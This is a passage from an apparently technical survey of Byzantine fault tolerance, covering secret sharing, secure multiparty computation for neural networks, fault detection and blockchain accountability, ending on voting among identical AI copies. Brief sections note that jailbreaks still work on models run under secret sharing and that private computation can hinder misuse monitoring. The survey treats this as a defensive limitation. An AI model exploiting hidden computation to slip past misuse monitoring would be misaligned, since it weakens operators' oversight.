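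It also requires more trust, because Sousa, Bessani and colleagues assume that the wormhole's components may crash but never come under the attacker's control. In their prototype, each component ran in a privileged virtual machine on the same computer as its replica, and the Xen software kept the two apart. A flaw in Xen that let an attacker reach the component from the replica would break this assumption, possibly on every computer at once.

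As a different safeguard, the other replicas could refuse to work with a machine until it proves that it has restarted with the right code. Some modern processors can certify this, but the other replicas would still need a reliable clock to detect when the proof was overdue.

### Restarting as a different program

Recovery alone removes the attacker but leaves the vulnerability in place. In *Proactive obfuscation*, Roeder and Schneider (2010) therefore periodically restart each replica as a new variant of the program. An automatic tool transforms the code without changing what the program does, and the resulting variants are likely to share fewer vulnerabilities. The restarts help limit how many replicas are compromised at the same time. They built two prototypes, a firewall that used state machine replication and a storage service that used quorums.

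Unlike Cox and colleagues' variants, randomised ones generally depend on secrecy, and restarting makes obsolete whatever an attacker has learned about them.

In the example with four replicas, suppose that breaking a variant takes ten days and teaches the attacker nothing about the next one. The operator restarts one replica every three days, so each variant runs for 12 days. Suppose also that the attacker has a separate team for every replica, and each team starts on a new variant immediately. Each team then controls its replica only for the last two days before the restart. The attacker loses that replica a day before compromising the next one, so no two are compromised at the same time. If the teams need only eight days, they control each replica for four days, and two are at times compromised at once.

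The relevant time is how long an attacker needs to adapt an attack to a new variant, which may be much less than the time needed to find the bug. Platania and colleagues acknowledge that the exploitable flaws remain, but that the attacker has to craft a new attack for each replica. Their system's compiler makes this harder by inserting instructions that do nothing, replacing others with equivalents, and rearranging how the program uses memory. At each restart, a security chip supplies a random 64-bit number, which the compiler uses to produce a new variant from a clean copy on a read-only disc.

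They also built a mathematical model of how likely such a system is to survive. It gives 95% confidence that the system will survive for 30 years, even if a replica has to transfer a terabyte of data after each restart. But the model takes the strength of a single replica as an input, and nobody can measure how long an unknown attacker will need to compromise one over the next 30 years. The model is more useful for comparing designs, for example to estimate how much safety an operator gains by restarting replicas more often or adding more of them.

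Randomising the code also leaves the program's logic unchanged. Platania and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker hides a database command inside ordinary input. If the program passes the command on, every variant will do so. An operator can remove such a flaw only by correcting the program, and the scheduled restarts are a convenient time to install the correction.

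## Secret sharing and secure multiparty computation

Replicating a service makes its data easier to steal, since an attacker who takes over any one replica can read everything on it. If each machine independently has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year, keeping four copies instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 3.9%.

Secret sharing splits a value into shares. A set number of shares is enough to recover the value, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate with the shares, so no party needs to see another's input. A malicious party can still supply a false input, even though no other machine receives the whole of it.

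### Any two of three shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with the problem of storing a cryptographic key. A single accident can destroy the only copy, but extra copies increase the risk of theft. Shamir cites a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. The cabinet would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme needs only one number per scientist.

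To split a secret into n shares so that any k of them can recover it, a dealer chooses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret. Party i receives the polynomial's value at x = i. Any k points determine the polynomial, just as two points determine a line. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime.

For example, let the secret be 7 and the prime 11, and let any two of three parties be able to recover the secret. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x:

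- Party 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10.
- Party 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11.
- Party 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

Parties 1 and 2 can recover the secret from their shares, 10 and 2. The slope of the line is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from the share at x = 1 gives the value at x = 0, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7.

On its own, party 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope. The share therefore reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power party 1 has. In ordinary arithmetic, without remainders, a share could leak information: if slopes ran from 0 to 10, a share of 2 would show that the secret was at most 2.

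With the same 1% risk per machine, an attacker has about a 0.03% chance of obtaining two of the three shares, and the secret survives the loss of any one share.

### Calculating with shares

Parties can add two secrets without communicating. Suppose a second dealer shares the secret 2 with the line 2 + 5x, so the parties receive 7, 1 and 6. Each party adds its two shares:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
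|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Shares of 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Sums modulo 11 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The sums lie on the line 9 + 8x modulo 11, so any two of them recover 9. The first two sums, 6 and 3, give a slope of 3 − 6 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11, and an intercept of 6 − 8 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. Multiplying a secret by a public number is just as easy, because each party multiplies its own share by that number.

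Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each party multiplies its two shares, the results are 4, 2 and 8, which are values of the product of the two lines, 3 + 8x + 4x² modulo 11. The constant term is right, since 7 × 2 = 14 is 3 modulo 11, but the polynomial has degree 2, so two shares are no longer enough to recover it. Another multiplication by a shared secret would raise the degree to 3, and three parties would have too few points. The product is also not a random polynomial of its degree, so its shares could reveal something about the factors.

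Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, solved both problems. Each party adds a random polynomial with constant term 0, which hides the other coefficients without changing the result. The parties then jointly cut off the terms of too high a degree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, use a newer method that relies on a random number prepared in advance. In a slightly simplified form, it works as follows:

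1. Before the calculation, the parties jointly create a random number that none of them knows, say 5. They share it twice, once with a polynomial of degree 2 (shares 8, 4 and 4) and once with a line (shares 9, 2 and 6).
2. Each party adds its degree-2 share to its product. The results are 1, 6 and 1 modulo 11.
3. All the parties send these results to party 1, which recovers the constant term from the three points. It gets 8, which is the product 3 plus the random 5. Since the 5 is random and unknown, the 8 reveals nothing about the product.
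4. Party 1 sends 8 to the others, and each party subtracts its share from the line. The new shares are 10, 6 and 2, which lie on the line 3 + 7x.

Any two shares now recover the product 3, and the parties can go on calculating.

Additions and multiplications are enough to compute any function of finite inputs. With bits, for instance, "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. But each multiplication of two secrets requires communication, and multiplications that depend on one another must be done in sequence. Bar-Ilan and Beaver (1989), in *Non-cryptographic fault-tolerant computing in a constant number of rounds of interaction*, considered this much interaction unacceptable in practice and showed that a constant expected number of rounds is enough for any finite function.

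### The ideal trusted party

The usual definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary ideal version in which every party privately sends its input to an incorruptible outsider, who calculates the function and returns to each party only its own output. The real protocol is secure if an attacker who corrupts some of the parties can learn or change only what the same attacker could in the ideal version.

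Security proofs use a simulator, a program that receives only what the corrupted parties would have in the ideal version and must produce messages that look like those of a real run. If it can, the real messages give the attacker no extra information, because the attacker could have generated them itself. In the multiplication example, party 1 received the total 8. The simulator can replace it with a random number from 0 to 10, since the real total is equally likely to be any of these. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses much the same method to prove the security of a protocol for neural networks.

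A secure protocol has the same limits as the ideal version. If two people add their salaries, each can subtract their own from the total to learn the other's. A corrupted party can also submit a false input, just as a faulty replica can misreport its thermometer reading.

### How many parties an attacker may corrupt

*General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* distinguishes passive corruption, in which the attacker reads everything a party holds, from active corruption, in which the attacker also takes full control of the party. The table gives the limits for n parties on a synchronous network with private channels between them.

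| Corruption | Further conditions | Parties the attacker may corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | Fewer than n/2 |
| Active | None | Fewer than n/3 |
| Active | A broadcast channel and a tiny probability of error | Fewer than n/2 |
| Active | Cryptography, and the attacker may stop the computation | Any number below n |

Ben-Or and colleagues proved the first two limits. For passive corruption, the sharing polynomial must have degree t so that t corrupted parties learn nothing. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t, and the parties need 2t + 1 points to determine it, so t must be below n/2.

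No method can avoid this limit without cryptography. Suppose two parties each hold a bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. If both hold a 1, neither may learn the other's bit, so the same conversation must also be possible if only one of them holds a 1, whichever one it is. Each party's messages depend only on its own bit, its coin tosses and the messages so far, so the same conversation must also be possible if both hold a 0, even though the answer should then be different. A larger group faces the same problem if the attacker can corrupt either half of it.

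Actively corrupted parties can submit false shares. With three shares on a line, one of them false, each pair gives a different secret and nobody can tell which is right. With four shares, the correct line passes through three of them and any other line through at most two, so the parties can identify the false one. In general, 3t + 1 shares are enough to correct t false ones. A corrupted dealer could also hand out shares that fit no single polynomial. Ben-Or and colleagues expose this by having the dealer use a polynomial in two variables, which gives each pair of parties common values to compare.

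The n/3 limit for active corruption also follows from the one-third bound on Byzantine agreement. Ben-Or and colleagues add that a broadcast channel does not remove the limit. Rabin and Ben-Or nevertheless reached n/2 with broadcast in 1989. The results are compatible because the 1988 protocol never makes an error, while the 1989 protocol has a tiny probability of error. Allowing for error lets parties attach tags to their shares that make a forged share almost certain to fail a check. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Completeness Theorem for Protocols with Honest Majority*, had already reached n/2 with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power.

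Fewer than half of the parties can be corrupted if the honest parties must always get a result. If any half of the parties might stop responding, the other half must be able to finish alone. But then any half, including a corrupted one, has enough information to recover the secrets.

Without an honest majority, the parties also lose fairness, the guarantee that either everyone gets the result or nobody does. Because messages arrive one after another, some party can work out the result first and then stop. Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can avoid this in general. Even in a joint coin toss, an attacker who controls half of the parties can bias the outcome by an amount at least inversely proportional to the number of rounds. Goldwasser and Levin describe a method that stays correct, private and fair with a faulty majority, under their own definition of fairness. If the honest parties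 accept that the attacker may learn the result and then stop the protocol, cryptography can protect their inputs even when only one party is honest.

### Renewing the shares

A mobile adversary who has years to collect shares may eventually obtain enough of them. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses this by renewing the shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. In its example, a secret has to last five years, and with weekly renewal the attacker must obtain enough shares within a single week.

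Renewal consists of adding a fresh sharing of zero. In the example with the secret 7, the line 0 + 4x gives the values 4, 8 and 1:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares of 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Shares of zero | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| New shares of 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, so any two of them still recover 7. Suppose an attacker stole party 1's old share, 10, and later steals party 2's new share, also 10. These two points lie on different lines. For every possible secret, exactly one old line and one new line fit them, so the attacker still knows nothing about the secret.

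The parties can renew their shares without reassembling the secret or letting any one party choose the line that the others add. Each party creates its own random sharing of zero and privately sends every other party one value. Each party then adds the values it receives to its old share and erases the old share. If a party kept its old share, an attacker who broke in later could combine it with another share from the same period.

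A corrupted party could destroy the secret by sharing something other than zero. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing, in which the sender publishes disguised versions of the polynomial's coefficients. Each recipient can check its value against these without learning the coefficients. The parties can also rebuild a share that one of them has lost, without revealing it to anyone else.

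The scheme needs a synchronous network and a broadcast channel, and it fails if the attacker corrupts half or more of the parties in one period. A party that is corrupt during a renewal counts towards the limit for both the period before and the period after. Renewal does not help if the attacker has already obtained enough shares in one period to reconstruct the secret, because the secret stays the same.

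### A hidden input can still be harmful

These methods do not by themselves protect against bad inputs. By definition, a secure protocol returns the output that an ideal trusted party would return. If the parties compute a function F on an input x, that output is F(x), even if it is harmful. The protocol's guarantee of correctness means that a limited number of corrupted parties cannot prevent it from delivering the harmful output.

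When several machines run a language model using secure multiparty computation, each may hold only random-looking numbers, but by combining their final shares they get the answer that a single machine would have given. Ma and colleagues compared their protocol with ordinary computation on 13 combinations of model and task, and accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The model therefore made mistakes about as often under the protocol as it did without it.

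Many systems change the model slightly because some of its steps are slow to calculate on secret shares. This might stop a malicious input from working if it depends on fine numerical details, but an attacker can design one for the changed model instead.

Hiding an input helps when seeing it would have corrupted the component. For example, a dishonest administrator who sees only random shares of a medical record cannot sell the record. A file that exploits a bug in the program reading it may also be harmless if no machine processes the original bytes.

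Even this protection works only if an honest party splits the input. In a scheme that needs k shares to recover the secret, an attacker who does the splitting can choose the secret and any k − 1 shares. When k = 2, for example, the attacker can send 10 to party 1 and keep the secret at 7 by choosing a line with slope 3. The attacker could use this to send a machine a share containing bytes that exploit its software.

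A jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to ignore its safety training, can still work even if no single machine reads the text. It acts through the model's whole calculation, which the parties reproduce step by step. If each component instead reads a legible part of the input, the components no longer compute the original F, so the same reasoning doesn't apply.

The parties could instead compute a function that first runs a safety filter and refuses bad requests. The same filter would help just as much on an ordinary server, so the benefit doesn't come from the secrecy.

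Ma and colleagues warn that private computation may complicate monitoring for misuse when that monitoring depends on seeing users' requests. They suggest limiting who can use the service and how often, and auditing outputs where the system reveals them.

### The cost of running neural networks on shares

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, without revealing inputs, weights or both. The largest conventional model any of them had run under full cryptographic protection, in 2024, had 13 billion parameters. The largest public models have more than a trillion.

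Das and colleagues also used published measurements to project how long larger models would take to run. The table shows the time for one pass through the model, which produces one token, roughly a short word or part of a word.

| System | Parties | Measured, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two, plus a trusted dealer | 23–38 seconds | About 2 minutes | About 6 minutes |
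| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours |

At PUMA's measured speed, a 200-token answer would take about nine hours. An ordinary server running a model with 70 billion parameters needs only tens of milliseconds per token, and Das and colleagues put the overhead for models of that size at three to five orders of magnitude. The rows cannot be used to rank the systems, because the systems' assumptions and hardware differ. Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of the 62 systems.

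SIGMA's times exclude preparation, in which a dealer supplies random data that the parties can use only once. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes of this data per pass, which would take about 20 minutes to transfer on a fast local network. A later system by Ma and colleagues needs somewhat less time and data. On a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 64 tokens, it took 10.6 seconds after preparation, compared with 12.5 for SIGMA, and used 160 gigabytes of one-time data instead of 175.

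Much of the overhead of computing on shares comes from operations that an ordinary processor does almost instantly. A neural network alternates large matrix multiplications with simple operations on single numbers, such as replacing negative values with zero. When the numbers are split into shares, even checking whether one is negative requires its own small protocol.

Adding parties would let a protocol tolerate more corrupt ones, but it would also increase the overhead further. Zhang and colleagues note that most protocols for neural networks support at most four parties. They extend the method to larger groups with an honest majority, but only against passive corruption, and they describe it for image-recognition networks rather than language models. In tests of small neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second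 to several seconds, even without a communication network between the parties.

Most of these systems also lack Byzantine fault tolerance. Of the 62 that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume passive corruption and only four allow for active corruption. The other systems' guarantees therefore do not cover a party that deviates from the protocol to change the model's answer. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-party system that protects against active corruption. *SMASH*, a later system of this kind, is designed to fix the "performance collapse" that its developers say occurs when earlier actively secure frameworks run large models.

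Trusted hardware, which isolates a calculation inside a protected part of the processor, adds far less overhead than secure multiparty computation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks that put this overhead below 7%. But the whole input then exists inside one machine, and its secrecy depends on the chip's protection rather than on an attacker's inability to corrupt several parties.

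## Detecting and proving faults instead of masking them

Quorums, voting and secret sharing are meant to keep a faulty machine from affecting the result, an approach called fault masking. Fault detection lets the fault happen and produces evidence of which machine caused it. Masking doesn't identify the faulty machine, so proactive recovery has to restart every replica.

### When detection is enough

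Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argued in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006) that detecting faults is often better than masking them. Masking f faults takes 3f + 1 machines in a practical system, but detecting them takes only f + 1, enough to ensure that at least one is correct. One machine can answer each request immediately while the others check its work later, when there is less traffic. Each machine therefore needs capacity only for the average load, whereas replicas that vote must all keep up with the peak. Detection also works when most machines are faulty, because a correct machine does not need a majority to recognise a violation.

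However, users may receive wrong answers until somebody detects the fault. A file server with regular backups can tolerate this if the fault is detected before corrupt data spreads to the backups. Later detection does not help if a faulty machine has deleted every copy of a document, an automated teller has paid out cash, or a flight computer has put an aircraft into a dive. Detection and masking also work together, since finding and repairing faulty replicas quickly makes it less likely that more than f are faulty at once.

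### How PeerReview catches a cheating server

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, turned the idea into a working system. In a toy example from the paper, server B has 10 units of storage to lend. It promises 8 units to client A and 5 to client C. Each promise looks fine to the client who receives it, so the clients can catch B only by comparing notes. PeerReview does this for them:

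1. Every machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Entry k has a hash, or short fingerprint, hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, sₖ, tₖ, H(cₖ)), where s is the entry's sequence number, t its type and c its content. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes.
2. When B sends A its promise, it attaches a signed statement of its latest sequence number and hash. This commits B to its entire log up to that point. A returns a signed acknowledgement that commits A in the same way. Neither can later deny the message, and neither can invent one, because the entry for a received message must include the sender's signature.
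3. A and C forward B's signed statements to B's witnesses, the machines assigned to check it. The witnesses ask B for the log entries that connect these statements. If B kept one log for A and another for C, no single chain of hashes fits both, and the mismatch proves that B cheated.
4. If B kept only one log, the witnesses replay it. They load a saved copy of B's state into a reference implementation, which is a trusted copy of the program B is supposed to run, and feed it the recorded inputs. The reference program makes C wait for storage, but the log shows that B granted the request.
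5. A witness publishes the relevant part of the log with B's signature. Any other machine can repeat the replay and reach the same verdict.

The program must be deterministic, as in state machine replication, or an honest machine could fail the replay. The witnesses must also be able to read the inputs, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise not replaying any part of the program that handles cryptographic keys or private text.

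### Why one correct witness is enough

A PBFT client waits for f + 1 matching replies because any single reply may be false. PeerReview's witnesses don't need to vote, because anyone can check their evidence without trusting whoever presents it. Faulty witnesses can suppress evidence but cannot forge the accused machine's signature, so one correct witness is enough to expose a fault that affects correct machines. If at most f machines are faulty, f witnesses per machine guarantee that every faulty machine has a correct witness, because at most f − 1 of the other machines are faulty. With fewer witnesses, PeerReview may miss a fault, but it never declares a correct machine faulty.

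A large system needs far fewer witnesses if it accepts a small risk that all of a machine's witnesses are faulty. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 machines are faulty. Guaranteeing each machine at least one correct witness would take 1,000 witnesses per machine. With ten witnesses chosen at random, the probability that all ten are faulty is about 10⁻¹⁰, so the chance that this happens to any of the 10,000 machines is about one in a million.

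### Silence is only grounds for suspicion

A machine that ignores a message leaves no signed statement that could prove it faulty. It may be refusing to answer, or the network may have lost or delayed the message. PeerReview therefore distinguishes exposed machines, against which there is proof, from suspected ones. When a machine fails to acknowledge a message, the sender passes the message to that machine's witnesses, who challenge it to respond. Correct machines can refuse to communicate with a suspected machine until it answers, and a correct machine that has been suspected can remove the suspicion by answering.

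Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on a video-streaming system in which 100 clients were supposed to pass content on to one another. A client that refused to forward anything soon stopped receiving content. One that forwarded content only when challenged still received most of the content, but sent more data than it would have by cooperating.

Some faults cannot be detected. A weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale can log and sign the false reading without breaking any rule. Faulty machines can also hide one another's faults, as long as those faults don't affect any correct machine.

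### What PeerReview costs

Signatures caused most of the delay that PeerReview added. An empty request to a file server took 78 microseconds on average without PeerReview and 1,624 with it, a difference that matters on a local network but hardly at all across the internet. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, because each server had to replay the work of two others in addition to its own. When requests came in short bursts and the servers postponed their audits, they were almost as fast as an ordinary server.

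In a peer-to-peer email system, assigning five witnesses to each machine raised average network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, if 10% of the machines could be faulty, the full guarantee would limit this system to about 130 machines on the home broadband of the time. The system could grow beyond 10,000 machines if its operators accepted a one-in-a-million chance that some machine's witnesses are all faulty and the same chance that a given violation goes unnoticed.

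### Two conflicting certificates

Consensus protocols can produce similar evidence without replaying anything. Suppose there are four replicas, each certificate needs three signatures, and two certificates from the same view assign different requests to position 7. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 signed one, and replicas 2, 3 and 4 signed the other. A correct replica never signs both, so anyone who holds the two certificates can prove that replicas 2 and 3 broke the rules.

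Any two certificates of 2f + 1 signatures from 3f + 1 replicas share at least f + 1 signers. This overlap keeps PBFT safe, and if too many replicas are faulty and a conflict still arises, it identifies at least f + 1 of the faulty replicas. The ability to identify them is called accountable safety.

A conflict between different views is harder to trace. Suppose replicas 1, 2 and 3 commit request A in view 1, and replica 1 executes it. The leader then changes, and replicas 2 and 3 falsely tell the new leader that they never prepared A. Replica 4 truthfully says the same. With these three reports, the new leader can propose request B for the same position, and replica 4 executes it. No replica has signed two requests in the same view. But if every message carries a signature and the new leader passes on the reports, replicas 2 and 3 have signed both a commitment to A and a statement that they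 never prepared it.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, found that such evidence can depend on details that do not affect a protocol's ordinary guarantees. They compared variants of PBFT and of HotStuff, a later protocol that needs less communication to change leaders. All the variants are safe when up to f of 3f + 1 replicas are faulty. The table shows what an investigator can prove after a conflict.

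| Variant | Detail that differs | Provable culprits | Honest replicas' records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | All messages carry signatures | f + 1 | 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | Some messages carry only codes that two machines share | None | Even all are not enough |
| HotStuff-view | Votes include the view number of an earlier certificate | f + 1 | 1 |
| HotStuff-hash | Votes include a fingerprint of that certificate | f + 1 | f + 1 |
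| HotStuff-null | Votes include neither | At most 1 | Even all give no more |

The authentication codes that made PBFT fast prove nothing to a third party. Sheng and colleagues construct two runs in which different replicas are guilty but the investigator receives identical records, so any verdict would convict an honest replica in one of the runs.

In HotStuff, it is hard to show that a replica changed its vote without a good reason. Later certificates can entitle even honest replicas to switch to another request, so the investigator has to find the first view in which replicas switched without such a reason. The investigator can do this if each vote includes a view number. A fingerprint of the message the replica was answering also works, but only if somebody still has that message. If votes contain neither, a guilty replica can refuse to reveal which message it was answering.

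The variants that identify f + 1 culprits do so only while at most 2f replicas are faulty. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) reports that some other protocols can identify culprits even if all but two replicas are faulty.

Sheng and colleagues prove that if a synchronous protocol uses only 2f + 1 replicas, an investigator can identify at most one culprit. Accountability may be more attractive as an addition to the simple protocols that most clusters already run. These tolerate only crashes, so one Byzantine machine can make their replicas inconsistent. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) shows how to modify a family of these protocols, including the widely used Raft and Paxos, so that an audit can prove which machine was responsible.

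### Deposits and penalties

Evidence deters an attacker only if it has consequences. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, each replica, called a validator, deposits money as a stake, which determines how much its vote counts. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, anybody can submit them as evidence, and the system destroys part of the validator's stake, a penalty called slashing. Ethereum uses slashing, and Casper, the part of its protocol that makes blocks final, is one of several designs that Sheng and colleagues describe as built around accountability.

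Slashing works only for offences that signatures can prove. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of research on Tendermint, describes a gap called amnesia. A Tendermint validator that has committed itself to one block may support another in a later round only if it has seen that more than two-thirds of the voting power backs the other block. Standard Tendermint does not punish a faulty validator that ignores this rule, because its two votes belong to different rounds and so don't contradict each other. Attackers with more than a third of the voting power could therefore split the chain without losing their deposits. Threshold signatures cause a different problem, because they combine many votes into one compact signature that doesn't show who signed.

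Penalties also come after the harm. If a merchant ships goods for a payment that later disappears, taking a validator's stake does not help the merchant unless the system uses it to compensate victims, as Lewis-Pye and colleagues suggest it could. The size of the deposits also limits the deterrent. If validators have staked $3 billion in total, a group with just over a third of the stake has about $1 billion to lose. That will not stop an attacker who expects to gain more, or one who only wants to destroy the system.

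Validators cannot be punished through their stake once they have withdrawn it. Those who once held more than two-thirds of the stake can withdraw it and then use their old keys to sign an alternative history that starts before the withdrawal. A newcomer sees two validly signed chains and cannot tell which came first. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi report a proof, from work on a system called Babylon, that no proof-of-stake protocol can make such attacks punishable without some outside source of trust.

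Babylon borrows that trust from Bitcoin. It timestamps validators' records on a separate chain that Bitcoin's miners maintain or, in a later version, on Bitcoin itself. When two histories conflict, newcomers reject the one with the later timestamp. A validator gets its deposit back only once the record of its withdrawal is buried deep enough in the outside chain and no proof of double-signing has appeared. This closes the gap only as long as no attacker can rewrite the outside chain.

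### Proving that somebody stalled the system

If a third of the validators stop voting, a protocol such as Tendermint halts. The silent validators leave no conflicting signatures as evidence, and they can blame the network for the missing votes.

Ethereum responds with an inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the stake of validators that don't take part. If validators with 40 of every 100 units of stake go silent, the other 60 fall short of the two-thirds needed to make blocks final. Once the silent validators' stake has shrunk below 30 units, the active 60 are more than two-thirds of what remains, and blocks can become final again. The leak doesn't establish who is at fault, so an honest validator with a broken connection loses stake too. If the network split in two for long enough, each side might also reduce the other's stake until it could finalise its own history. Lewis-Pye and colleagues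 call the mechanism a heuristic whose guarantees remain unclear.

Let x be the largest share of any sufficiently long period during which the network may be unreliable. For protocols that meet the usual guarantees under partial synchrony, it is possible to prove who caused a stall only if x is below one-half and fewer than half of the validators are faulty.

One method modifies Tendermint so that validators record whom they blame whenever they see no progress. While the network is reliable, honest validators never blame one another, and because they are the majority, no majority can blame an honest validator. If the network is reliable in most periods, a validator that a majority blames in most periods must be faulty. Attackers could try to avoid conviction by taking turns staying silent, so the full rule discards periods in which a majority blames fewer than a third of the validators, or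 in which the blamed group overlaps too little with the groups from other periods. At least one attacker then receives enough blame to be convicted.

With 300 validators, up to 120 of which may be faulty, the method can identify about 100 culprits if the network is always reliable and about 80 if it is unreliable a third of the time.

The limit on faulty validators is one-half because, if half of the validators could convict the other half of staying silent, a dishonest half could convict the honest one. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) showed that timestamps on Bitcoin do not remove this limit unless the validators upload the full contents of their blocks. Babylon's separate chain can instead handle stalls by making validators publish their votes there before a deadline and slashing those whose votes are missing, but this requires messages to arrive within a known delay.

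These results show that a failure to respond can sometimes be proved, but the proof is weaker than two conflicting signatures from the same machine. Conflicting signatures are conclusive however the network behaved, while a verdict about silence may be wrong if the network was unreliable for longer than the designers assumed. Detecting silence also takes more messages. According to *The Fault Detection Problem*, the overhead grows with the square of the number of machines if they all have to agree on the verdict, whereas the overhead of detecting wrong messages grows only in proportion to the number of machines.

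### Replaying a shared flaw

All of these methods define a fault as a departure from the protocol or program. Haeberlen and colleagues compare this to enforcing the letter of the law rather than its spirit. For example, if a shared storage system allows users to contribute no space, no detector can report those who contribute none as faulty.

Audits also miss faults caused by a bad input. If a request makes the program return a harmful answer, a replica that returns it has followed the program correctly. A witness that replays the log with the same program gets the same answer and judges the replica correct. The UK flight-plan system would have passed such an audit, since the reference program would also have confused Deauville with Devil's Lake. Checking for conflicting certificates doesn't help either, because there are none when all the replicas sign the same wrong answer. If the request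 is a "query of death", one that crashes the program, replaying it may crash the witnesses' copies too.

A different reference program can reveal some of these errors. Haeberlen and colleagues found that when machines run separate implementations of a protocol and each checks the others against its own, PeerReview exposes differences between the implementations in unusual cases. But this gives up the guarantee that no correct machine is ever convicted, which depends on everyone having a valid copy of the right program. A mismatch shows only that two programs differ, so it is a reason to investigate rather than punish. This check also misses any mistake that both programs share.

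Auditors could instead check the log against a written specification, as Haeberlen and colleagues suggest for internet routing. The flight-plan system's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, so an audit against it might have caught the mistake that a replay would have repeated. This works only where somebody can define a correct answer precisely enough for a machine to check.

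## Identical AI copies facing an adversarial input

Once a company has trained an AI model, running many copies costs little more than the computing time. The company could have the copies vote, so that the others override one that goes wrong. Whether this works depends on whether copies fail by chance or because somebody chose an input that makes them fail.

In October 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), treated reliability amplification and security amplification as separate problems. Reliability amplification means combining copies of an AI that rarely fails into a system that fails even more rarely. Security amplification means making it harder to find inputs on which the AI behaves unacceptably.

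### Three copies deliberate and vote

Christiano hoped to build a strong AI out of many calls to a weaker one, but failures accumulate across the calls. If each call fails 1% of the time and any failure spoils the answer, an answer that takes ten calls is bad almost 10% of the time. Repeating the construction a few times would make failure nearly certain, so the scheme needs a way to reduce the failure rate.

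His scheme takes three copies, each of which fails with a small probability ε. They discuss the decision, each proposes an action, and each then approves or rejects every proposal. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Suppose ε is 1%:

- At least two copies fail with a probability of about 3ε², or 0.03%. The scheme cannot cope with this.
- Exactly one copy fails with a probability of about 2.9%. The outcome then depends on whether the two good copies can recognise good proposals.

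If the good copies always succeed, the group fails only 0.03% of the time. If they let the bad proposal through one time in ten, it fails 0.32% of the time. If they cannot tell the proposals apart at all, it fails about 1% of the time, as often as a single copy. Christiano regarded a fall in the failure rate from ε to about ε² as the best case and thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely.

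Voting among samples from one model can work very well on easy steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that keeps sampling answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. The wrong answer then wins with probability

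1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.1 and k = 8, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is about one in 43 million, so a million-step task would succeed about 98% of the time. With p = 0.6, the same rule would choose the wrong answer 96% of the time.

### Three differences from ordinary redundancy

Ordinary majority voting relies on healthy computers giving identical results. Christiano listed three ways in which his problem is harder.

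Voting among copies may not work when an AI has many acceptable answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among the 100 at random. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and the vote can't identify a bad one. Unless the copies can recognise each other's good answers, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Rodrigues and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with file servers that listed directories in different orders, and solved it by defining a standard order. Nobody has a comparable standard form for essays or plans.

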